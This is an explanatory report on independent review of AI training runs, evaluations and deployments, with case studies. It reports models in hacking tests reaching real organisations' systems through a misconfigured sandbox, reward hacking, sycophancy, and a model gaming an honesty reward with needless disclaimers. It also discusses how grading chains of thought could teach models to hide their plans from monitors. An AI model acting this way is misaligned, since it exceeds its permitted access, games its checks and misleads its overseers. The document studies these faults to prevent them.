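# Independent technical review of procedures for AI training runs and deployment configurations

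## What is an independent technical review, and what does it examine in AI work?

An independent technical review is an examination of a plan for technical work by a qualified person who did not write the plan and who judges it independently. Organisations use these reviews where a mistake in the plan would be expensive or dangerous, and where the plan's author may be the person least likely to notice it. The practice has a long history in software on which lives depend. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies Press chapter from a committee that studied the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, reports that most critical US Department of Defense projects already had some form of it.

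In artificial intelligence, the plans are instructions for training, testing and releasing a model. The written instructions and the settings they call for are the *procedure*, and the person or team who writes it is the *planner*. The settings actually in use on the machines are the *configuration*, which should match the procedure but does not always.

### Runs, evaluations and deployments

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the first phase, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, in a very large collection. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, describes one such run in unusual detail in *The Smol Training Playbook*. Its team trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on about 11 trillion tokens, using 384 processors for nearly a month.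 For the first 8 trillion tokens, the mix was 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Later stages added better code and mathematics, then worked examples of reasoning. The team set the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, at 0.0002, and the batch, the amount of text used for each adjustment, at 2.36 million tokens. Such settings are called hyperparameters. Engineers also save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at a given moment, so that they can test the model during training and return to an earlier state.

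After pretraining, developers usually turn to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic score, called the reward, strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe an RL environment as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effect, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds a prompt, such as "make a pivot table of revenue by region", and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. The people they interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by looking up a bug fix in a later version of the same code. Developers also need to set the difficulty so that some attempts succeed and others fail, because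 otherwise the model learns nothing from the task.

An evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, without changing its parameters. The test environment matters as much as the questions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the current rules that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets for outside testers of hacking ability. By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The testers must confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model given an impossible one often looks for a way around it. The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions, and it must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

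Deployment begins when a developer releases a model to certain users or applies it to real work. Those users may be the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment, where employees use a model for practical work, from external release. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A deployment configuration covers much more than the model, since the same checkpoint can be harmless or dangerous depending on its safeguards.

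| Activity | What the procedure normally fixes | Rules for stopping and going back |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Data mix for each stage, hyperparameters, number of tokens, how often to save a checkpoint | Signs of trouble that justify a pause; the checkpoint to return to |
| RL run | Starting checkpoint, environments and their shares, reward, hyperparameters, network access, monitoring | Number of steps; evidence of reward hacking that halts the run; the checkpoint to return to |
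| Evaluation | Checkpoint, tasks, prompts, tools, network access, safeguards in force, number of attempts, scoring | Actions by the model that end the test |
| Deployment | Checkpoint, standing instructions to the model, tools, permitted users, safeguards, monitoring | Incidents that lead to withdrawal; the earlier version to restore |

An invented instruction for an RL run makes the reviewer's job more concrete:

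> Continue from checkpoint 4200 on coding mix 7, with the same learning rate as before. Reward is the share of unit tests passed. Keep the network off, except for the package server. Stop after 2,000 steps, or earlier if reward drops. If the model starts cheating, roll back.

A competent engineer could start this run within minutes, and it might go well, but a reviewer would still have questions. "As before" could mean the learning rate at the start of the previous run or the much lower one at its end. The package server may hold a finished copy of the program that a task requires the model to repair. If the model can edit the unit tests, it can pass them all without writing any useful code. The stopping rule would not catch this, because it triggers when the reward falls and reward hacking makes the reward rise. The last sentence does not specify a test for cheating, a person to look for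 it or a checkpoint to restore.

### Reviewing, verifying and auditing

All of those questions arise from reading the instructions before anyone carries them out, which is what reviewing a procedure means. This kind of review is especially good at finding instructions that would do damage even if everyone followed them exactly, like the stopping rule above. It works better when the reviewer has a standard to compare the document with. Anthropic introduced one in the spring of 2026, when it rebuilt its RL training system. Rewards and environments now have to conform to an agreed specification, and the company required a new certification for every repaired environment before it could be used in another run.

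Verifying the configuration is a separate job, done at the machines. For the invented run, an engineer would try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails, then read the learning rate from the running program instead of from the document. The two jobs catch different errors. Verification would miss a bad stopping rule if the machines were using that same rule. Reading the prompt could not have revealed the problem in incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, where the prompt stated that the model had no internet access but a mistaken setting had left the connection open. Anthropic's rules for testers therefore call for a check of the isolation before every evaluation. The check has to be repeated because live settings change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists configuration drift, a system's gradual departure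 from its approved settings, among the things that need continuous automated monitoring.

An audit examines the records of what happened afterwards. For most of its evaluations before the July incidents, Anthropic relied only on audits, using automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. An audit can reveal faults nobody thought to look for and improve the next procedure. However, it comes too late to protect the run it examines, and reviewing only a sample leaves some of the record unread.

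Developers' statements about their checks are hard to compare because the vocabulary is not settled. In the National Academies Press chapter, verification means showing that software matches its specification, and validation means showing that it meets its operational goals, though the committee concedes that practitioners no longer distinguish the two. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim. The "frontier AI audit" they propose is an examination by outsiders with access to confidential information, and it may continue throughout a model's development. When a company announces that it has audited a model, readers therefore need to know what the auditors examined and when.

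A reviewer may also have to judge a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Its four parts are the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. In the paper's sketch of a case for a public release, the scope includes who can access the model and which safeguards are in place, and the objective is to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker.

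A procedure might tell engineers to keep the network off, and a safety case gives the reasons for believing that a run with the network off is safe enough. The argument therefore depends on how closely the machines' actual setup matches the procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues note that even in the older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do.

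### What makes a review independent

Independence is a matter of degree, and it helps to consider separately who wrote the procedure, what the reviewer has heard about it, whom the reviewer reports to, and whether the reviewer can stop the work.

A reviewer most obviously lacks independence when they wrote the procedure themselves. The person who planned the hypothetical run knows what "as before" meant and will read the right meaning into it every time.

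A reviewer's independence also depends on what they have already heard, which is easier to overlook. The National Academies Press committee held that reviewers must form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. Suppose a planner asks a colleague, "I make the learning rate 0.0002, does that look right?" This is a primed check, a second check by someone who already knows the first answer. In an independent double check, the colleague works out the value alone before the two compare answers. Shared tools can undo this separation, since a fault in a common test program may hide the same error from both people. The committee wanted reviewers to have their own tools, or else to run extra tests on the shared ones.

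What happens to an unwelcome finding depends on whom the reviewers report to. For managerial independence, the committee requires reviewers to belong to a separate organisation and to choose for themselves what to examine and how. Ideally, they also present their findings to the developers and to management at the same time. The committee added financial independence because whoever controls the budget can end a review by moving the money elsewhere. The same pressure exists at AI companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that safety teams there may have to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a release date.

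An independent reviewer may be free to write any report but have no power to delay a training run. Reviewers can also have the power to stop a run without being independent of it. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines call for several senior managers to review the safety case for a training run, including heads of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each has the right to veto it. The guidelines also make the research managers in charge of the run answerable for the safety case, so a manager could hold a veto while having a stake in the run going ahead.

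The common forms of review run roughly as follows, from least to most independent:

1. *Self-check.* The planner rereads the procedure.
2. *Colleague on the same team.* Someone else reads it, but shares the planner's manager, checklists and deadline. The National Academies Press committee thought that reviewers embedded in this way could "only barely be thought of as independent".
3. *Separate department.* The reviewer answers to different management within the company. Peer pressure remains, and a common culture makes it likelier that both sides will leave out the same thing.
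4. *Outside company under the same programme.* The reviewer works elsewhere but takes direction and money from the manager who also oversees the developers.
5. *Outside organisation with its own reporting line and budget.* The US Navy did this for the software of its Trident submarines, with one laboratory writing the code and another examining it.

More independent reviewers do not necessarily find more errors. Reviewers inside a company already know the system. The US Air Force told the committee that the farther a review team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. Such a delay is a serious drawback when a training run lasts a month. Outside reviewers of AI work also often cannot see the confidential details where an error would be.

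### The question to answer

Compared with one planner's judgement, how many more errors does an independent review catch before they do harm, and at what cost?

The baseline is a careful planner who has already reread the procedure and run the usual automatic tests. If that planner leaves *E* errors in the document and the reviewer finds a fraction *s* of them, the review removes *E* × *s* errors, provided that somebody then corrects them. The fraction has to be measured on errors the planner missed, because a reviewer who spots nine in ten mistakes in an ordinary document may do much worse on those a competent colleague has already missed. "Harm" covers a wasted run or a false test result as well as injury to anyone outside the company.

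Published figures rarely fit this comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Many errors had therefore survived the earlier checks. But Anthropic had also asked the environments' owners to test and repair their own work during the freeze, and it has not said how many of the faults they would have found without help. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so errors that had been noticed stayed in training.

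A review takes up the reviewer's hours, can raise false alarms that take time to check, and can delay the run. If SmolLM3's 384 processors had stood idle for one day while a reviewer read the procedure, Hugging Face would have lost 9,216 processor-hours, or about 3% of a month's run. By comparison, a fault found after about 1 trillion tokens made the team start again, discarding work equal to about 9% of the planned total. The amounts are far greater for the largest developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter rules for training environments brought significant costs and delays to its research, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Those costs came from isolation and monitoring, and having a second person read the instructions should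 cost much less. The fairest test of review would compare it with giving the planner the same extra hours, since the planner may catch some of the same errors on a second look.

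## What has gone wrong when AI runs, tests and releases were set up incorrectly?

AI developers have published accounts of training runs, evaluations and releases that went wrong because of how people had set them up. In several cases the machines did not follow written instructions that were sound, and in others they followed instructions that were themselves wrong. The most complete record is of the hacking tests behind Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure.

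### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computer systems. Outside companies, including the Israeli security firm Irregular, build and help run some of these tests. The tests in question were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag, from another machine on the network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. It set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

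The machines were in fact connected, and in a few runs models used the connection to enter the systems of organisations unrelated to the exercise. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before a public release, because the tests are meant to measure what the underlying model can do. Network isolation was therefore almost the only protection for outsiders.

Neither company knew about the connection until late July 2026. Anthropic later conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it had needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. When one company writes the prompt and another builds the environment, each can easily assume that the other has tested the isolation.

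On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models had got out of an isolated test environment, which led Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, four of them repeats of one exercise. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

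That search was incomplete because the AI agent used to pick out the relevant transcripts missed a set from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A simple scan looked for traces of internet use, such as public network addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Neither company had noticed the fault for about six months.

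Anthropic and Irregular have described the incident's cause in several ways, and the differences affect what a review needs to check. In July, Anthropic wrote of both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" of the machines. If the companies misunderstood each other, Irregular's engineers may have built what they thought Anthropic wanted, and somebody could have found the conflict by comparing the two companies' written specifications. If they agreed on a sealed environment and an engineer set a control wrongly, comparing the documents would not have revealed the error. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* gives another version, in which the misunderstanding had left the environment connected and the models did not "escape" from it.

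By September, Anthropic described the immediate cause as a configuration error in the outermost layer of its partner's environment. In July it had considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it now counted the models' biased reasoning about whether their targets were real as a second failure. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

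Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, made public in October, gave another description of the open connection. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report on the filing, attributes it to an error during tests with a partner, "despite instructions that web access be disabled". If those instructions went to Irregular's engineers, the companies had agreed on a sealed environment, and a misunderstanding is less likely. But the phrase could also loosely describe the prompt, which only the model would have read.

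In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported, and described "a misunderstanding due to an error". He said the isolation controls were not set up as intended for those particular tests, and the repair was simple enough to finish the same day. Lahav has released few technical details, so outsiders cannot tell which control was wrong or who last changed it. Bloomberg also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google had disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. These three companies and Anthropic all depended on Irregular, and none of them caught the problem in time.

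These accounts could all be true, since a misunderstanding can easily lead a hurried engineer to choose the wrong setting. Whichever is right, trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have exposed the open connection, which makes it the most useful check. Anthropic lists this kind of check, applied to every access path, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with monitoring runs live and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

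Reading transcripts was a much weaker protection. The six runs first identified were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, so someone reading a random 1% would have had only a 6% chance of opening any of them. Other runs probably contained harmless signs of a live connection, which would improve those odds, but only for a reader looking for them.

A review of the written procedure would still have been worthwhile, because the open connection was not the only fault. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompts had. In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real company with an active website, which a reviewer could have discovered with a quick web search. In the January exercise, the task was impossible, according to NDTV, and the model could not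 abort it, according to Anthropic's summary. A review on paper might have missed both of these problems, and someone would probably have had to attempt the exercise to find them.

### Training runs that rewarded the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. This is useful only if training does not reward or penalize the chain of thought's content, because a model that loses reward for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try not to base rewards on the chain of thought.

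At Anthropic, a configuration error gave the reward calculation access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the RL episodes (single attempts at a task) used to train Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of its training.

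At the time, Anthropic's review system automatically checked all environments before and during training runs, and people ruled on the ones it flagged. But Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. When it discovered that some runs had trained on the chain of thought, it traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software underlying its environments, where untidy code had built up over time.

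Someone could have caught the larger error with fairly little work, by drawing 100 episodes at random and reading the exact text that went into the reward calculation. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that all 100 would be clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. To find a fault that rare, engineers could test each environment separately before the run, by replacing only the chain of thought in a finished transcript and computing the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the calculation includes text that it should exclude.

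Both checks work only if the person making them knows the rule. A reviewer who didn't could read all 100 inputs and see nothing odd about the model's reasoning being there. Something like this seems to have happened with an older model, Claude Opus 4, whose chain of thought was also exposed. In that case Anthropic appears not to have been clear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice, so there was no settled instruction to compare the live system with.

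OpenAI made nearly the same mistake. It had a policy against grading chains of thought directly, but a new automated system found that some RL runs had done so by accident. Those runs contributed to several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the graders, which are language models that read transcripts and assign scores, could see the reasoning of the model in training. Redwood, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

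How much damage this did is uncertain. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The fault's duration is stronger evidence for the value of review than its effects are. It persisted through several model releases, even though OpenAI had a written policy against it, until somebody built a tool to check whether the runs complied.

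*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an error OpenAI made while training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that people liked. The team meant to reward continuations that people would rate highly and to penalise the model for straying too far from its original language. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model remained fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else.

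The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism that would have let any rater halt the run, like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the assembly line. Before the run, an engineer could also have scored one good continuation and one terrible one and confirmed that the good one received the higher reward. Stopping mechanisms also need testing. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop failed during a training run, which continued for about two and a half hours until engineers halted it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

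Other training faults do not show up in any setting. In some of the RL environments for Mythos Preview, the prompt mentioned a reviewer, and a separate reward was meant to encourage honesty. As far as Anthropic has described, both worked as designed. In February 2026, however, its staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn the honesty reward. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments. Someone reading the procedure carefully might have predicted the disclaimers, since a model can easily collect a reward for admitting doubt by admitting it everywhere. The notes to an imaginary reviewer would have been much harder to foresee, and the realistic way to find them was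 to watch the model's output during the run.

A later decision about Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because Anthropic had tested the alternatives and still came to regret its choice. Anthropic had to decide whether to include a few new training environments that taught the model to respect limits, for example by accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. It trained one version with these environments and one without them. The version without them also had a changed reward that discouraged unnecessary questions to the user.

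Anthropic's staff were unsure of the environments' quality and had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation the company had previously seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the hacking-test incidents, the company concluded that leaving the environments out had been a mistake.

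Part of the evidence for that conclusion comes from an experiment in which Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from midway through the RL run and trained a new branch with a more diverse set of alignment environments. It then placed the models in 12 simulated situations designed to tempt them into biased reasoning, and graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. The new branch averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. However, the experiment used more environments than Anthropic had ready when it made the decision, so the few it had then might have helped less. At that point the company also had no test aimed at this behavior, which it had not been tracking closely.

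### Releases and live services

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of past answers. OpenAI's pre-release procedure included automatic evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small group of users, but no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts.

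In this case, there is no sign that the live system differed from the plan. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The evaluations looked good, and trial users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back a release that the measurements supported. It released the model on 25 April and later described this as "the wrong call".

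Within two days, OpenAI saw that the model was endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans in ordinary use. It changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. A reviewer who read the release plan beforehand could have seen that it included no way to measure sycophancy, even though it added a reward that depended on pleasing users and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Only testing the trained model could have shown whether the combined changes would make it sycophantic. The testers' unease was the best evidence available, and it might have been enough if they had had the authority to delay the release.

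xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, required employees to submit changes to Grok's standing instructions for code review, but someone bypassed this procedure in May 2025. According to a statement xAI posted on 15 May, somebody made an unauthorised change early the previous morning to the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users discovered it when Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects.

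One person could change xAI's live system without involving its reviewers. The quality of those reviewers was not the issue, because almost anyone who read the new instruction before it went live would have objected. Automatically comparing the instructions in use with the last approved version could have raised an alarm within minutes. A system that refused unapproved text would have prevented the change, and this is roughly what xAI promised to introduce.

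The faults that Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) were much more difficult to see. The company runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and intends users to get answers of the same quality from all of them. In August and early September 2025, three unrelated faults lowered the quality for some users:

- *Misdirected requests.* From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for extremely long documents. The share was 0.8% at first. A routine change to the balancing of traffic on 29 August made it much larger, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
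- *Corrupted output.* On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally chose wildly improbable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.
- *A compiler bug.* In the same week, engineers rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an older workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. The removal exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

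Anthropic had checked these changes with its usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and had released them to a small group first. The benchmarks did not reflect users' experience, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic eventually investigated after users complained. The overlapping faults confused the engineers because symptoms differed between platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations they could examine.

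No single check would have caught all three bugs. Routinely comparing the server each request reached with the intended one would have caught the misdirected requests. Catching the corrupted output would have required running ordinary English prompts on each type of hardware and searching the answers for characters that did not belong, a test Anthropic has since added. The compiler bug was the hardest for a reviewer to catch, because Anthropic's own code could be correct and still produce wrong results. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. A colleague who remembered why the workaround existed might have asked for more tests before its removal, but only running the new code under realistic conditions could have revealed the problem.

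### Which check would have revealed each fault

In most of these failures, comparing the procedure with the live system would have exposed at least one fault, while a careful reading of the plan would clearly have helped in only two. However, a collection of public failures probably understates the value of reading procedures. When a reviewer spots a bad instruction and the planner corrects it, there is no incident to publish, so the faults that reading catches best are the most likely to be missing.

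Published incidents are also unrepresentative in other ways. They exclude errors that nobody has noticed, and studies of silent errors suggest that machine learning produces many of these. Anthropic appears so often here at least partly because it publishes long accounts of its mistakes, so its prominence is not evidence that it makes more of them than its competitors. Some faults are found only because a worse one prompted a search. After the July incidents, for example, Anthropic examined recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising any outside system. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents of varying severity, according to an Axios report summarised by Tom's Hardware, and the public knows the details of very few.

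Hindsight also makes the checks look more reliable than they would have been, because the right test is easy to name once the fault is known. A reviewer in January 2026 would have had to think of testing the internet connection among hundreds of other settings. The table below gives the earliest kind of check that could have revealed each fault, assuming the reviewer was looking for it. Some cases appear more than once because they involved several faults.

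| What could have revealed the fault | Case | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the procedure | Irregular's hacking tests, 2026 | Prompts did not specify which systems were in scope |
| Reading the procedure | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Release plan had no test for sycophancy |
| Comparing the procedure with the live system | Irregular's hacking tests, 2026 | Internet connection open |
| Comparing the procedure with the live system | Anthropic's RL runs, 2026 | Reward calculation could read the chain of thought |
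| Comparing the procedure with the live system | OpenAI's RL runs for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models | Graders could read the chain of thought |
| Comparing the procedure with the live system | Grok, 2025 | Live instructions differed from the approved ones |
| Comparing the procedure with the live system | Claude's servers, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong type of server |
| Comparing the procedure with the live system | GPT-2 fine-tuning, 2019 | Sign of the reward reversed |
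| Only running it | Irregular's January exercise, 2026 | Task impossible to complete |
| Only running it | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Model wrote to an imaginary reviewer |
| Only running it | Mythos 5, 2026 | Omitted environments left the model more prone to biased reasoning |
| Only running it | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Changes that looked good separately produced sycophancy together |
| Only running it | Claude's servers, 2025 | Corrupted output; hidden compiler bug |

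## Why are written instructions for machine learning often incomplete?

An engineer can check a live system against its procedure only where the procedure is specific, and machine-learning procedures often aren't, commonly for four reasons. The software applies default settings that the procedure doesn't mention. Planners leave out what they take for granted. Some instructions name a goal, such as "isolated", without a test for it. Finally, reviewers would most like to know how the trained model will behave, but nobody knows that until the run is over.

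### Settings left to the software

Training programs have many settings with default values, and an instruction as short as "train the model with PPO" leaves most of them unspecified. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, and engineers usually take it from a software library. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five libraries' versions of PPO on 56 games. Three versions played better than humans in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The team read the source code and traced the differences mainly to inconsistencies in how programmers had implemented the algorithm.

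A list of hyperparameters can leave out details that affect the results. In a pilot study, researchers gave five implementations of an older algorithm, DQN, the same hyperparameters and still got very different results. A DQN agent explores by sometimes acting at random, but less often as training goes on. One library, Stable Baselines3, starts reducing the randomness immediately, whereas Google's Dopamine starts much later. The choice of library can also change a study's conclusions. When the same researchers repeated a published experiment with a different implementation of one algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

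Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that most of PPO's advantage over an earlier algorithm, TRPO, came from details of the code. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) lists five changes to the original algorithm in OpenAI's widely used version of PPO, including rescaled rewards and a learning rate that falls during training. A reviewer who compared a training plan with the original description of PPO would have had no reason to ask about these changes.

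Missing settings are probably the easiest gap to close. The program can print every setting it will use, including defaults, and the planner can attach the list to the procedure along with the exact software version. The reviewer can then question each value, although a list of several hundred doesn't show which ones the planner thought about.

### What the planner knows but did not write down

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, study the unwritten knowledge that someone needs in order to rebuild a published method. They use a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins:

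- *Relational knowledge* is detail that authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work. "Same learning rate as before" is an example from the invented RL run.
- *Somatic knowledge* comes from experience and is hard to put into words. An engineer may sense from a graph that a run is about to fail without being able to say exactly why.
- *Collective knowledge* consists of a community's habits, such as standard ways of preparing data, which nobody writes down because everybody follows them.

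A planner can supply relational knowledge when a reviewer asks for it. Somatic knowledge is harder to get, and the reviewer may have to watch a short trial run to acquire it. The researchers built an AI agent that looks for the missing knowledge in the code of related papers, in the results of running its own attempts, and in practices common to larger groups of papers. On 40 test papers, its code's performance differed from the official code's by 10% on average. A reviewer may therefore be able to recover much of what planners leave out without their help, but only if the reviewer can run the code.

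Reviewers may also fail to notice that anything is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes an agent that did not know a software project's unwritten rules. With full confidence, it submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Nothing the agent could see suggested that it should investigate further. A human reviewer who is new to a project can easily be in the same position.

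Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) show in *SciCoQA* that omissions are harder to find than contradictions. They collected 92 real mismatches between scientific papers and their code and asked 22 language models to find them. The best models, which are older than today's leading ones, found 46.7%. They did best when the paper described a step that the code lacked, and worst when the code contained an important step that the paper didn't mention. A reader can look for each of the paper's steps in the code, but to find an omission from the paper, the reader has to decide which of the code's many unmentioned details should have been included. Without the paper, the best-performing models found only about half as many of the real mismatches as they did with it.

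### Goals without a test

Suppose a procedure requires an "isolated" environment. One engineer may take this to mean nobody outside can connect to the machines. Another may think the machines cannot connect to anything outside, and a third may allow an exception for the server that supplies software packages. All three would approve the instruction. Anthropic and Irregular may have misunderstood each other in this way.

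"Use high-quality data" is even less definite. It could mean that the text contains no duplicates, that an automatic filter scored it highly, that people found a sample well written, or that it contains none of the questions in a later evaluation. A data set can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use "contract" to mean an explicit statement of expected behavior that a test can prove false. Procedures can include contracts too, such as "No program in the sandbox can open a connection to an outside address", which one successful connection would disprove. For data, a planner might write, "In a random sample of 200 documents, a reader finds at least 190 coherent." If only 90% of all the documents were coherent, the sample would pass less than 1% of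 the time. A reviewer may still think coherence is the wrong standard or 190 is too low, but the planner and reviewer are at least discussing the same requirement.

### Results that nobody can predict

D'Amour and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if a procedure had no missing details. They call it underspecification, a word people also use for instructions that leave out something the engineer needs to know. In their sense, a training pipeline is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind that the developer kept out of training).

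For example, suppose a model consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and both training and testing check only whether *x* + *y* = 10. The pairs (9, 1) and (5, 5) both get full marks. But if the model's usefulness to customers depends on *x* − *y*, the first pair gives 8 and the second gives 0. Training does not favor either pair, and the test cannot detect the difference.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real systems by training models with the same pipeline and varying only something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The models scored about equally well on held-out data. The researchers then stress-tested them by comparing results for different groups of people, using inputs that differed from the training data in a particular way, or changing one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed.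 They found signs of underspecification in every area they tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

The differences between models from the same pipeline were the important evidence. If all the models had become worse by the same amount, the training data might have been to blame. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Retraining it with another seed would probably not help, because the marks do predict the diagnosis in that data. With an underspecified pipeline, however, changing only the seed may determine whether the model behaves well.

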